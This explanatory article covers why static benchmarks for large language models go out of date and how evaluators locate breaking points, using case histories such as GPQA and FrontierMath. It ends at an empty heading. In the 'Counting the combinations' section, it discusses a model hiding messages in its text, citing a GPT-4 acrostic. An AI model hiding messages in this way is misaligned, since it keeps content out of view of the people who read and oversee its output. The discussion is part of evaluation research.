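# Why static benchmarks for large language models are hard to design, and how evaluators find where model behaviour breaks

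## What benchmarks, prompts and breaking points are

A large language model is a program that takes in text, called a prompt, and produces more text. Researchers mostly measure and compare these models with benchmarks, which are sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Most benchmarks are static, meaning the items and the scoring rule stay the same for every model tested, so two models released years apart can be given identical questions. But designers have to finish a static benchmark before the models it will test exist, so they have to guess what those models will be able to do. They often guess wrong, and models become too capable for the questions or fail in ways that no question covers. Evaluators (the people who test models) then need other ways to find out where a model breaks. They collect mistakes that users post in public, organise searches for new ones,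 and run experiments in which they change a prompt, a task or the size of a model step by step.

### Prompts

A prompt is the text given to a language model. The model continues it by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word and adding it to the text. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) showed that their model, GPT-3, could do new tasks this way with no further training if the prompt described the task or contained solved examples. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

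Few-shot prompting means putting a few solved examples in the prompt before the question. One of Brown and colleagues' illustrations starts with an instruction to translate English to French, lists pairs such as "sea otter => loutre de mer", and ends with "cheese =>". The natural continuation is "fromage". *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, reprints this illustration. A prompt with no examples is zero-shot, and one with a single example is one-shot. For few-shot tests, Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100 examples, as many as would fit within GPT-3's limit of 2,048 tokens (word fragments).

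A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) elicited it by changing the solved examples in the prompt. In their illustration, the model must work out how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the example in the prompt gave only a final answer. When the same example spelled out its arithmetic, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and correctly answered 9. Holtzman and Tan (2025) recount in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* that other researchers later got a similar effect without worked examples by adding "let's think step by step" to the prompt, and that developers then trained models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 to reason this way.

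The apples example matters for testing because the result flipped while the question and its correct answer stayed the same. Holtzman and Tan conclude that every evaluation tests a language model together with a prompt and a method for choosing words from the model's predictions. A benchmark score therefore describes that whole combination, even when a leaderboard lists only the model's name.

### How a benchmark produces a score

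To build a benchmark, designers choose a skill, such as solving arithmetic word problems. They write or collect items that require it, along with an answer key, and set a scoring rule. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure, in which each item gets a 1 or a 0 and the benchmark reports the average. Exact match is a harsh scoring rule because it gives credit only when the whole answer is correct, so a model that gets nine digits of a ten-digit product right scores the same zero as one that writes gibberish.

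Nobody can test a system on every input it might receive, so a benchmark serves as a proxy for performance in real use, as Nguyen (2026) puts it in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*. How good a proxy it is depends on its items. Dynamic benchmarks renew their items over time to keep them useful, often with inputs that current models get wrong. Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) note in *BetterBench*, a review of benchmark quality, that renewal may help when items have become too easy or have leaked into training data, but that it makes results harder to compare.

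The same review advises authors to state a benchmark's floor and ceiling. On a multiple-choice test with four options per question, a model that picks at random will average 25%, which is the floor. If the answer key is wrong for 5% of the questions, a model that always picks the truly correct option will lose those items and score 95%, which is the ceiling. Differences in skill can only show up in the 70 points between. A score in that range can also overstate how many questions a model can work out, because some guesses are correct. Ignoring errors in the key, a model that can work out 60% of the questions and guesses on the rest will score 60 + 40/4 = 70% on average.

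Faulty items are common. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) re-examined a widely used multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge and estimated that 6.49% of its questions contain errors. Among the virology questions that the researchers checked, the figure was above 57%. Some of these errors are unclear wording rather than wrong answer keys, so the score ceiling is not simply 100 minus 6.49. The study also notes that a model should not be able to reach a wrong key by reasoning, so a model that matches one may have memorised the test during training. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found errors from older benchmarks unchanged in newer ones that had borrowed their items.

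A benchmark reaches saturation when the best models score near its ceiling and their scores no longer tell them apart. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, require both conditions and supply an index of how tightly the top scores cluster. They call a benchmark stagnated if the leading models are indistinguishable but all score around 40%, since better models may yet spread out on it. Whether two scores can be told apart depends partly on the number of questions. On a 1,000-question test, scores of 93% and 94% each have a standard error (the typical size of chance variation) of about 0.8 points. If the two results are independent, the gap between them would have to exceed roughly two points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Scores near a ceiling of 95% leave little room for a gap that size.

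### Performance and behaviour

An average can also hide differences in how models fail when their scores are well below the maximum. If two models each score 70% on a four-option test of 1,000 questions, 300 of which contain a negation ("Which of these is not a mammal?"), Model A's 300 errors might be spread randomly across the test, while Model B gets exactly the 300 questions with a negation wrong because it answers each as if the "not" were missing.

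The two have the same performance, meaning how well a model does on a task, as a score. They differ in behaviour, which Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2023), in *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science*, define, roughly, as a rule that predicts some feature of a model's output from its input. For Model B one short rule predicts every result on the test. It also predicts what will happen on tests with a different mix of questions, where the tie between the models disappears:

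| Share of questions with a negation | Model A's expected score | Model B's score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | 90% |
| 30% | 70% | 70% |
| 50% | 70% | 50% |

Model B scores 0% on the negated questions, far below the 25% expected from blind guessing, which strongly suggests that it is following some rule. A score at chance level doesn't provide this evidence. *How Language Models Process Negation (2026)* reports accuracies of about 50%, roughly chance, on negated prompts and notes that this could mean either near-random answers or a systematic bias towards the answer that fits the prompt without its negation. The researchers suspected a bias and looked for it in checkpoints saved during one model's training. Accuracy on negated prompts had first fallen sharply and then recovered, which fits a bias that formed early better than it fits guessing throughout.

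Real systems have come close to Model B. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) tested commercial programs that classify text as positive or negative. The programs failed almost every time the negation came at the end, as in "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." Burnell and colleagues describe a face recognition system that was 90% accurate overall at labelling faces as male or female, but misclassified 34.5% of women with darker skin, compared with 0.8% of men with lighter skin. Finding such a pattern requires the result for each item, but Burnell and colleagues cite an analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported these results. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that researchers should be required to release them.

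Sorting the errors can mislead even when every result is available. *SciTrek (2025)*, a test of numerical reasoning over long scientific articles, has 132 questions with a negation. Seven of thirteen models scored below 5% on them, and none scored above 19%. The negation may have had little to do with these scores, although they resemble Model B's pattern. Of the 132 questions, 94 also involved relational filtering, the question type on which every model did worst. When the researchers read the reasoning of three models, they mostly found sound plans but miscounted references.

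The solution is to change only the negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) paired questions from six benchmarks with versions containing "not" or an equivalent. When a model had answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated version 37% to 71% of the time, depending on the model. For example, a model making this error would still answer "Madrid" when asked what is *not* the capital of Spain. The rate was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and about 40% for Claude Sonnet 5, so these models fall somewhere between A and B. The researchers could also make the rule slightly more precise, because the six open models they studied repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it originally.

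### Breaking points

A breaking point is the place along a scale of inputs where a model stops behaving as it did before. Evaluators look for breaking points along four scales in particular.

- **Wording of the prompt.** Adding "not" is a single step on this scale. Longer series of changes need some measure of distance, such as the share of characters that differ from the original.
- **Difficulty or length of the task.** An evaluator might add steps to a puzzle or pages to a document. On a set of puzzles with strict rules, *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) found that success usually held steady at low complexity and then dropped fast beyond a threshold that differed from task to task.
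- **Number of examples in the prompt.** This runs from zero to as many as the model's input limit allows.
- **Size of the model.** Here the prompt stays fixed and the evaluator compares models. Brown and colleagues trained smaller versions of GPT-3, starting at 125 million parameters, for this purpose. An ability that is absent in the smaller models and present in the larger ones, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolation, goes by the name of emergent ability.

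To locate a breaking point, evaluators have to decide how large a change in behaviour counts as a break. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) altered grade-school maths problems at five levels of severity and defined a model's "Collapse Point" as the lowest level at which its accuracy drops below 80% of its accuracy on the unaltered problems. A model that starts at 95% collapses when it falls below 76%, and one that starts at 50% collapses when it falls below 40%. Using each model's own baseline makes weak and strong models comparable. However, the 80% threshold is a convention, and the Collapse Point doesn't show whether accuracy fell gradually or suddenly. A model whose accuracy slides from 95% through 91, 87, 83 and 79 to 75% has its Collapse Point at level five, as does a model that holds 95% for four levels and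 then drops to 20%. Only the second model shows a sharp transition, which is a large change in behaviour over a small change in prompt, difficulty, length or model size, and evaluators need the accuracy at every level to tell the two apart. Golsefid also found that the level at which a model failed varied with the kind of alteration, so it makes little sense to give a model's breaking point without naming the scale it was measured on.

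### Finding a failure and testing it

Evaluators have to suspect a weakness before they can measure it. Holtzman and Tan use "exploratory prompting" to mean trying new inputs to discover behaviour that nobody had listed, and "prompting study" to mean an experiment that varies prompts systematically to test a stated hypothesis. They distinguish both from prompt engineering, the search for the prompt that gets the best result on a particular task, which need not explain why that prompt works.

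One of their cases shows how exploration can lead to a planned comparison. Researchers at Microsoft explored an early version of GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, and reported surprising abilities. Another group then varied the tasks systematically and found the limits of one of these abilities. Some of the tasks used shift ciphers, in which each letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The model could decode text in such a cipher but had trouble encoding it. It coped with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are common on the internet, but did much worse with other values.

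An explorer who tries hundreds of prompts and reports the three strangest outputs has shown that those outputs can occur, but not how often, because the explorer chose them for their strangeness. A prompting study can estimate how often an output occurs and can produce evidence against its hypothesis, but it covers only the variations its designer thought of. Exploration and prompting studies depend on each other, and Nguyen observes that AI research as a whole leans heavily towards exploration.

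What evaluators can conclude about a model's failures depends on how they found them. The record of past benchmarks shows how long each set of questions kept separating models, and so how well its authors had guessed what would stay difficult. A user's public post can show that a failure happened, often with one model on one day. An organised search, by people or other models, also counts the attempts that found no failure, so evaluators can estimate a failure rate for the kinds of input tried. Controlled changes to a prompt can identify the cause of a failure. Tests of rising length or difficulty can locate a breaking point, as long as nothing else changes. Comparisons across model sizes can show whether evaluators could have predicted the larger models' behaviour from the smaller ones, though the result may depend as much on the scoring rule as on the models.

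## The argument that test authors cannot foresee new behaviour

Holtzman and colleagues argue against relying on benchmarks because models can behave in ways that nobody has thought to test for. They introduce the argument with an imaginary model, the "Newformer", which a company has just released. It works nothing like the Transformer, the design behind GPT-3 and most other large language models, yet it beats every Transformer on the great majority of benchmarks. No other lab can afford to train a copy, and smaller versions lack its interesting behaviour. Researchers would learn from the scores that the Newformer is better, but not how it gets its answers, where it will fail or what else it can do.

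Holtzman and colleagues argue that benchmarks can provide hints of unknown behaviour but can't be used to discover it. They also argue that scores don't describe the behaviour that produced them, and that each new behaviour combines with every task evaluators already test.

### Hints and discoveries

Suppose the Newformer scores 85 on summarising news articles and 40 on summarising court rulings. It may handle legal language badly, or it may copy out the first few sentences of any document, which works for news because journalists put the main facts first. The scores fit both explanations, so someone has to read the summaries, or move the main facts of a news article to the end and see what the model does. The gap between the scores suggests where to look, and Holtzman and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful for this.

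Their main example of a discovery comes from GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in 2019 and had trained only to predict the next word of web pages. People online often write "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") before a short summary of a long post. When a prompt consisted of an article followed by "TL;DR:", GPT-2 produced something like a summary. Holtzman and colleagues find it hard to imagine how benchmarking could have revealed this behaviour. In their account, researchers noticed it by inspecting GPT-2's output and only then tested it on benchmarks.

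Radford, Wu and colleagues reported the benchmark results in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. They added the cue to news articles, kept the first three sentences that GPT-2 generated, and scored them with ROUGE, which measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with that of a human-written one. The table gives the average of three versions of ROUGE, on a scale from 0 to 100.

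| Summary | Average ROUGE |
|---|---|
| First three sentences of the article | 31.55 |
| GPT-2 with "TL;DR:" | 21.40 |
| Three random sentences from the article | 20.98 |
| GPT-2 without the cue | 15.03 |

An evaluator who saw only the score of 21.40 would have little reason to think that GPT-2 was summarising, since random sentences score almost as high. Radford and colleagues read the output and found that it resembled summaries but often got details wrong, such as how many cars were in a crash. The score dropped by 6.4 points without the cue, which is good evidence that the cue matters, but only someone who already suspected this would have run the comparison.

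The history is more mixed than Holtzman and colleagues suggest. Radford and colleagues say they started with the hypothesis that a large enough model would learn to perform tasks that people demonstrate in ordinary web text, and tested it on existing benchmarks. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which announced GPT-2, calls some of the results "surprising", and at least one of these came from a benchmark. The team had removed non-English pages from the training data, leaving only about 10 megabytes of French. GPT-2 still outperformed several earlier systems on a French-to-English translation test, though the best system of its kind scored almost three times as high.

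So a benchmark can reveal that a model has an ability nobody expected, but only if its items already test for that ability.

### What a score leaves out

Holtzman and colleagues compare benchmark scores to a bicycle's performance data, from which nobody could reconstruct its gears. Their example from language is summarising news articles, which are full of names that may never have appeared in a model's training data, so the model has to copy them from the article.

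*Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) describes a summarization system that can copy words from the article. For each word of the summary, the system calculates the probability of generating the word from its own vocabulary rather than copying it. If that probability is 0.2 and half of the system's attention is on the name "Buhari", the chance of copying the name is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, even if the name is missing from the vocabulary. A system without this mechanism could not write the Nigerian politician's name, and it turned his confidence that he could "thwart" criminals into confidence that he could "destabilize nigeria's economy".

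Copying raised the score for overlap of single words from 31.33 to 36.44, and discouraging repetition raised it further to 39.53. These scores don't measure how much the final system copied. See and colleagues had to compare its summaries with the articles to find that it copied whole sentences 35% of the time, against 1.3% for the human-written summaries. Using the first three sentences of each article as its summary scored 40.34, more than the trained system. But "smugglers profit from desperate migrants", a valid summary of one of the articles, would have scored zero because it shares no words with the human-written one.

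Holtzman and colleagues' other example is SNLI, a dataset of about 570,000 sentence pairs. A system reads the first sentence, the premise, and decides whether the second, the hypothesis, is definitely true, definitely false or possibly true. For "Two dogs are running through a field", a true hypothesis is "There are animals outdoors", and a false one is "The pets are sitting on a couch". The task should be impossible without the premise.

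In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on only the hypotheses from the SNLI benchmark. It chose the right label 67.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always picking the most common label. The classifier relied on the habits of the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses. They often used "nobody" or "no" to make a sentence false, and general words such as "animal" to make one true. Their instructions included an example about dogs, which probably encouraged some of these habits. SNLI's designers would have had to foresee how people would write the items as well as how models would answer them.

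A system could score 67% without the premise, but this doesn't prove that better systems ignore it. Gururangan and colleagues found that the best of three leading systems got 93.4% on the items their classifier had solved and 72.7% on the rest, and concluded that such systems rely heavily on these clues. But the remaining items may also have been harder for other reasons.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this more directly. They kept each hypothesis and rewrote its premise so that the correct label changed. For the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert", for example, they changed the setting in the premise from a green field to the Sahara. A system that ignores the premise must give the same answer both times. Their model scored between 76% and 90% on five of the six kinds of label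 change, so it was mostly using the premise. It scored only 42% on the sixth, where the label went from possibly true to definitely true. A broader study, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), found that whether models rely on part of the input depends on the task and the data.

These disagreements support Holtzman and colleagues' claim about scores. Researchers could see how well systems did on SNLI but still disagreed about what the systems were doing, and they needed new inputs to make progress. Passing the hypothesis-only check wouldn't have resolved the disagreement either. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) describes a version of SNLI in which each hypothesis appears three times, once with each label, and the premise is just the name of the label. A classifier that sees only the hypothesis can do no better than chance,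 but one that also sees the premise can read the answer from it.

Newer benchmarks have similar flaws. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to pick the correct option without seeing the question. It scored 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, a later version with ten options, where chance is 10%. They note that a model that sees the question does not necessarily use the same shortcut.

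When a model picks the correct option without seeing the question, there is more than one possible explanation. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question with the options Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might choose the can because it is the only drink, which is a trick for passing tests. It might also have inferred from the options that the question is probably about recycling, which comes close to answering the question as intended.

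Having language models write the test items does not solve the problem. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a classifier trained only on SNLI's hypotheses scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on a similar dataset written by GPT-4.

### Counting the combinations

Holtzman and colleagues then imagine a language model that can hide complex messages in its text while doing something else. They illustrate this with a limerick GPT-4 wrote about generative models, in which the first letters of the five lines spell "pooch". GPT-4 also hid the word in a short computer program. Both examples needed so much human selection that Holtzman and colleagues did not think GPT-4 could do this in general.

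An ordinary poetry benchmark would miss this, since a limerick with a hidden word can earn the same score as one without. An evaluator could write a benchmark for hidden messages, but would also want to know whether the model can hide them in translations, summaries and code. Each new behaviour therefore has to be tested on every existing task. With 30 known behaviours and 40 tasks, that takes 30 × 40 = 1,200 tests, and one more behaviour adds 40. If evaluators also want to test what happens when two behaviours occur together, the 30 behaviours form 435 pairs, which require another 435 × 40 = 17,400 tests.

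The arithmetic is right but overstates the work, because some pairs make no sense and evaluators can test a random sample of the others. Evaluators also need to describe only the 30 behaviours and 40 tasks, 70 things in all, and can then generate the combinations. This is what Holtzman and colleagues mean when they call behaviours building blocks for evaluation. A 31st behaviour that nobody has noticed is a harder problem, because all 40 of its tests are missing and evaluators cannot tell this from their list.

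### Measuring a behaviour in bits

Holtzman and colleagues also define behaviour formally. A model M takes an input x and a source of randomness r, since models often choose their words partly by chance, and returns an output M(x, r). A behaviour B takes only the input and returns a feature B(x), such as a prediction that the output will get stuck repeating itself. The definition contains no answer key, so a behaviour can describe mistakes as easily as correct answers.

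The value of a behaviour is the mutual information between its predictions and the model's output:

I(M; B) = H(M) − H(M | B)

Here H(M) is the entropy of the output, meaning how uncertain an observer is about it on average. H(M | B) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the behaviour's prediction. Both are measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin.

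Suppose that each prompt contains one of eight names, all equally common, and that the model replies with a single name. The proposed rule is that the model will copy the name in the prompt. Without this rule, an observer would consider all eight names equally likely as replies, which is log₂ 8 = 3 bits of uncertainty. If the model always copies the name, the rule removes all of this uncertainty and is worth 3 bits.

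Suppose that the model copies half the time and otherwise picks one of the other seven names at random. An observer who knows the rule still has 1 bit of uncertainty about whether the model will copy. In the half of cases where it doesn't, the observer has another log₂ 7 ≈ 2.81 bits of uncertainty about which name it will pick. The remaining uncertainty is therefore 1 + 2.81/2 ≈ 2.40 bits on average, so knowing the rule reduces the uncertainty by only about 0.60 bits.

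A rule's value also depends on the inputs. If every prompt contains the same name, a model that always copies the name will always give the same reply. The rule is then worth 0 bits because there is no uncertainty to remove, even though the model hasn't changed. Similarly, if none of a benchmark's prompts contain "TL;DR", or if all of them do, the presence of the cue can't explain any differences between the model's outputs.

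Mutual information alone would reward some useless explanations. The best predictor of a model that ignores randomness is the model itself, but a copy of a model doesn't explain it. Holtzman and colleagues therefore look for the behaviour that minimises

|C(B)| + α H(M | B)

where |C(B)| is the number of bits needed to write the rule down and α is the weight on what it leaves unexplained. Say that α is 1,000 and that the copying rule takes 50 bits to write. With no rule, the total is 3,000. With the rule, it is 50 for the model that always copies and about 2,450 for the one that copies half the time. A complete copy of a model with a billion parameters, at 16 bits each, would cost 16 billion. The formula can rank rules that researchers propose, but they still have to think of them.

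### What authors can foresee

Test authors may not need to predict how a model will behave if they can predict what people will want from it. For example, GPT-2 was tested on news articles from a collection that See and colleagues had used two years earlier, and collecting them did not require knowing about the "TL;DR" cue. People will presumably want accurate summaries and translations from future models too.

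This is a good reply for someone choosing a summariser, who mainly needs to know whether the summaries are good, but it helps less with behaviour that nobody asked for. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes directed evaluation, which starts from a chosen target such as a particular risk, from exploratory evaluation, which may suggest new targets. A list of human tasks supports only directed evaluation. Holtzman and Tan later defended exploratory prompting as a form of behavioural science.

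The hidden-message example also shows that test authors can foresee some machine behaviours, because Holtzman and colleagues described this one when, in their judgement, no model yet had it. People hid messages in text long before computers existed, so the idea was available. Elsewhere they mention a better example of behaviour that is hard to foresee. In 2022, two researchers reported that certain nonsense words consistently made the image generator DALL·E 2 draw particular kinds of things. Others disputed the finding, but a test author working from a list of human tasks would probably not have thought to check for it.

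Holtzman and colleagues expect benchmarks to remain the best way for different labs to compare models. They object only to relying on benchmarks alone to find or define behaviour.

### Whether named behaviours last

If static benchmarks go out of date, a list of behaviours might too, since the Newformer may not show any of the listed behaviours. Holtzman and colleagues consider this very unlikely as long as developers train models to imitate things that people understand. They also point out that methods for studying a model's internal parts have already failed to carry over from one design to the next, whereas researchers have observed copying in both Transformers and the earlier recurrent networks.

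Copying tasks have since also exposed a weakness in state space models, which compress everything they have read into a memory of fixed size. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) compares these models with Transformers. Copying 300 random letters from a 26-letter alphabet requires about 300 × 4.7 = 1,410 bits of memory, and the paper proves that a model whose memory is more than one bit short must fail more than half the time. Jelassi and colleagues also gave trained models a phone book in the prompt and asked for a number from it. The Transformers did much better than state space models of similar size, even though the state space models were better at predicting text.

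The closest real models to Newformer are the linear models in *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025), which also have a memory of fixed size. Allen-Zhu trained 64 models with up to 8 billion parameters, some linear and others Transformers. The linear models matched or beat the Transformers on average across 13 standard benchmarks. Allen-Zhu then gave the models a few statements about when people were born, mixed with 500 tokens of unrelated text, and asked for one of the birth years. Every linear model did worse than the Transformers of its size, and no linear model could retrieve the years reliably. Allen-Zhu's explanation is that the standard benchmarks mostly test knowledge stored in a model's parameters, which linear models are good at.

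Researchers knew to look for this weakness because they already had a name for the behaviour. The weakness now affects how they build models. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) describes hybrid designs that restore a few of the Transformer's attention layers, which look up earlier text, to repair copying and recall. Linear models are less unfamiliar than the Newformer, so this example doesn't prove that today's vocabulary would still be adequate after a complete change of design. But it is evidence against relying on an average of familiar benchmarks, even for the comparisons that Holtzman and colleagues think benchmarks do best. Allen-Zhu's retrieval task could itself serve as a good static benchmark, though, now that someone has identified the behaviour it should measure.

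Most of the argument would hold even if nobody ever trained another model. Different strategies could still produce the same score, and a benchmark would still miss abilities that its items don't call for. Only the claim that test authors can't plan for new behaviour depends on speed, because it assumes that models improve faster than researchers can get to know their output. If progress stopped, researchers exploring the models could gradually write tests for the unexpected behaviour they found and catch up, although Holtzman and colleagues believed in 2023 that cataloguing the models already released would take decades. If a new model arrives before the tests inspired by the last one are ready, test authors stay behind. Finding out how often that happens requires evidence about how long actual benchmarks last.

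## Case histories of benchmarks built to stay hard

Five well-known benchmarks were made difficult in different ways, and only some of their papers state how long they were expected to stay hard. BIG-Bench and TruthfulQA date from before ChatGPT, GPQA from 2023, FrontierMath from late 2024 and Humanity's Last Exam from January 2025.

### BIG-Bench and TruthfulQA

BIG-Bench started as an open call for tasks that researchers believed were beyond the language models of the day. About 450 authors contributed, and the collection came out in 2022 with 204 tasks, from finding checkmate in one move to guessing a film from a row of emoji. The organisers rescaled the scores so that 100 stood for very good performance, and the best models stayed below 20.

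Within months, a change in prompting removed part of this difficulty. Later in 2022, Mirac Suzgun and colleagues selected 23 tasks on which no language model had yet beaten the average human rater, and called them BIG-Bench Hard. When they retested existing models with chain-of-thought prompts, Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, beat the average rater on 17 of the 23.

By early 2025 the leading models had near-perfect scores on many of the 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, so a team at Google wrote a harder replacement for each one. The team kept raising the difficulty until two reference models both scored below 70% on every task. On the finished set, BIG-Bench Extra Hard, the best general-purpose model averaged about 10% and the best reasoning model about 45%. These averages are harmonic means, which give low scores more weight.

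TruthfulQA (2021) tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, using 817 questions such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans wrote questions that some people would answer wrongly, tried them on the largest GPT-3, and threw out most of those it got right. That left 437 questions, and they wrote another 380 similar ones without trying them on the model. The best model they tested answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person. Larger models generally did worse, presumably because they had learned the misconceptions better.

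Lin and colleagues predicted that making models bigger would improve truthfulness less than training them to do something other than imitate web text. GPT-4's results fit this prediction well. According to OpenAI's 2023 report, the model was only slightly better than its predecessor before training on human feedback, and reached about 60% accuracy on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA afterwards. But Lin and colleagues did not foresee that their answer options would give away many of the answers, as the hypotheses written by SNLI's crowd workers had. In 2025, Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja found that a few simple rules could pick the right option 79.6% of the time with the question hidden.

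### Questions for experts

GPQA used human test-takers to set its difficulty. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote multiple-choice questions. Other specialists in the same field answered them, as did skilled people from other fields, who could use the web freely. The specialists averaged 65%, while the people from other fields averaged 34% after spending more than half an hour per question. GPT-4 scored 39%, and random guessing would score 25%.

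GPQA came out at the end of 2023, before reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI's o1, the first of these, scored about 78% in late 2024 on GPQA Diamond, the benchmark's 198 best questions. Specialists recruited by OpenAI scored about 70%. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, argues that GPQA was not saturated until the winter of 2025, two years after its release. Google reported 91.9% for Gemini 3 Pro that November. The questions went on separating models for about a year after o1 overtook the specialists, although some people say GPQA lasted only one year, until about that point.

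For Humanity's Last Exam, the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI collected about 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, with $500,000 in prizes. Contributors first had to try each question on several leading models, and only questions that the models failed went forward. GPT-4o then scored about 3% on the exam and o1 about 9%. The developers expected these scores to rise and thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025. In November of that year, Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.5% without tools.

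In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, replaced the exam in its rankings with HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 68%, a score that isn't comparable with the earlier ones because the questions differ. It got 78% on the half of the questions that mainly require reasoning and 58% on the half that test knowledge. GPT-6 Astra also got 78% on reasoning, but only 50% on knowledge. Much of the exam's remaining difficulty is therefore in knowing obscure facts.

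### FrontierMath

With funding from OpenAI, Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of original problems written by mathematicians. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours. Each problem has one exact answer, often a very large number, so a program can check it and a model has almost no chance of guessing it. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the model may run Python code while it works and use up to a million tokens per problem.

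At launch, leading models solved less than 2% of FrontierMath's problems, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmark FrontierMath exposes the relativity of measuring artificial intelligence*, although they scored above 90% on earlier maths tests. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (He, 2026) describes a feeling at the time that the benchmark would be safe for years and that models would not exceed 5%. The mathematician Terence Tao predicted that the hardest problems would "resist AIs for several years", and his colleague Igor Pak thought that some might resist them for 50 years, according to AI World.

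OpenAI's o3 reached about 24% soon after the launch. Epoch then commissioned a harder set, Tier 4, from a group of mathematicians that included He. Epoch described its 50 problems as short research projects, "with some potentially remaining unsolved by AI for decades" (quoted in *AI co-mathematician*, 2026). The best scores changed as follows.

| Date | Main set (Tiers 1–3) | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
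| Late 2024 | 2% | – |
| Mid-2025 | – | 6% |
| October 2025 | 29% | 13% |
| End of 2025 | 41% | – |
| May 2026 | – | 48% |
| September 2026 | 94% | 98% |

OpenAI reported the 98% in *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of the model. By 12 September, AI systems had between them solved every Tier 4 problem, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. The tier had been expected to last "decades" but lasted little more than a year. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* says that OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 private problems and their solutions, which is a reason to be wary of its models' scores. That access can't explain the whole result, though, because the problems Epoch kept from OpenAI were solved too.

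Some of the rise in the table comes from repairs to the test. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags were probably valid. A month later, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, for a total of 147 of the original 350 (42%).

These errors change the meaning of earlier scores. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* reported that 57% of the problems had been solved in at least one model run. If a third of the problems had wrong answer keys, a model that solved every problem correctly would have scored only about 67%, so part of the apparent limit on the models came from the test.

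The same goes for the 48% score on Tier 4 in May 2026, when *AI co-mathematician*'s system of cooperating agents solved 23 of the 48 private problems. Epoch later corrected or removed 19 of the tier's 50 problems. At the extreme, if all 19 were private and impossible to score on as written, only 29 problems could have earned a point, and 23 would be 79% of them. The system also had no token limit, unlike the models in Epoch's usual tests. The rise from 48% to 98% in four months therefore reflects better models, a better answer key and different token limits, and the published totals don't show how much each contributed.

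Epoch AI has since turned to problems that no human has solved because, according to its *FrontierMath* page on open problems, models were already close to solving the hardest problems that top experts could set with known answers. The mathematicians who proposed the open problems graded them by importance in advance. As He reports, AI systems had solved ten of the 49 by autumn 2026, five alone and five with people.

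| Grade | Posed | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | 22 | 6 |
| Solid result | 18 | 2 |
| Major advance | 6 | 1 |
| Breakthrough | 3 | 1 |

The numbers are small, but there is no evidence in them that the more important problems were harder for AI. A problem also stops being useful for distinguishing between models once someone publishes a solution, because later models may learn it in training.

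*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 problems that were still open in August 2026, chosen from a well-known list that grew out of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the proof, on a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and four other models scored zero, which is similar to the first scores on FrontierMath.

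### Filtering against today's models

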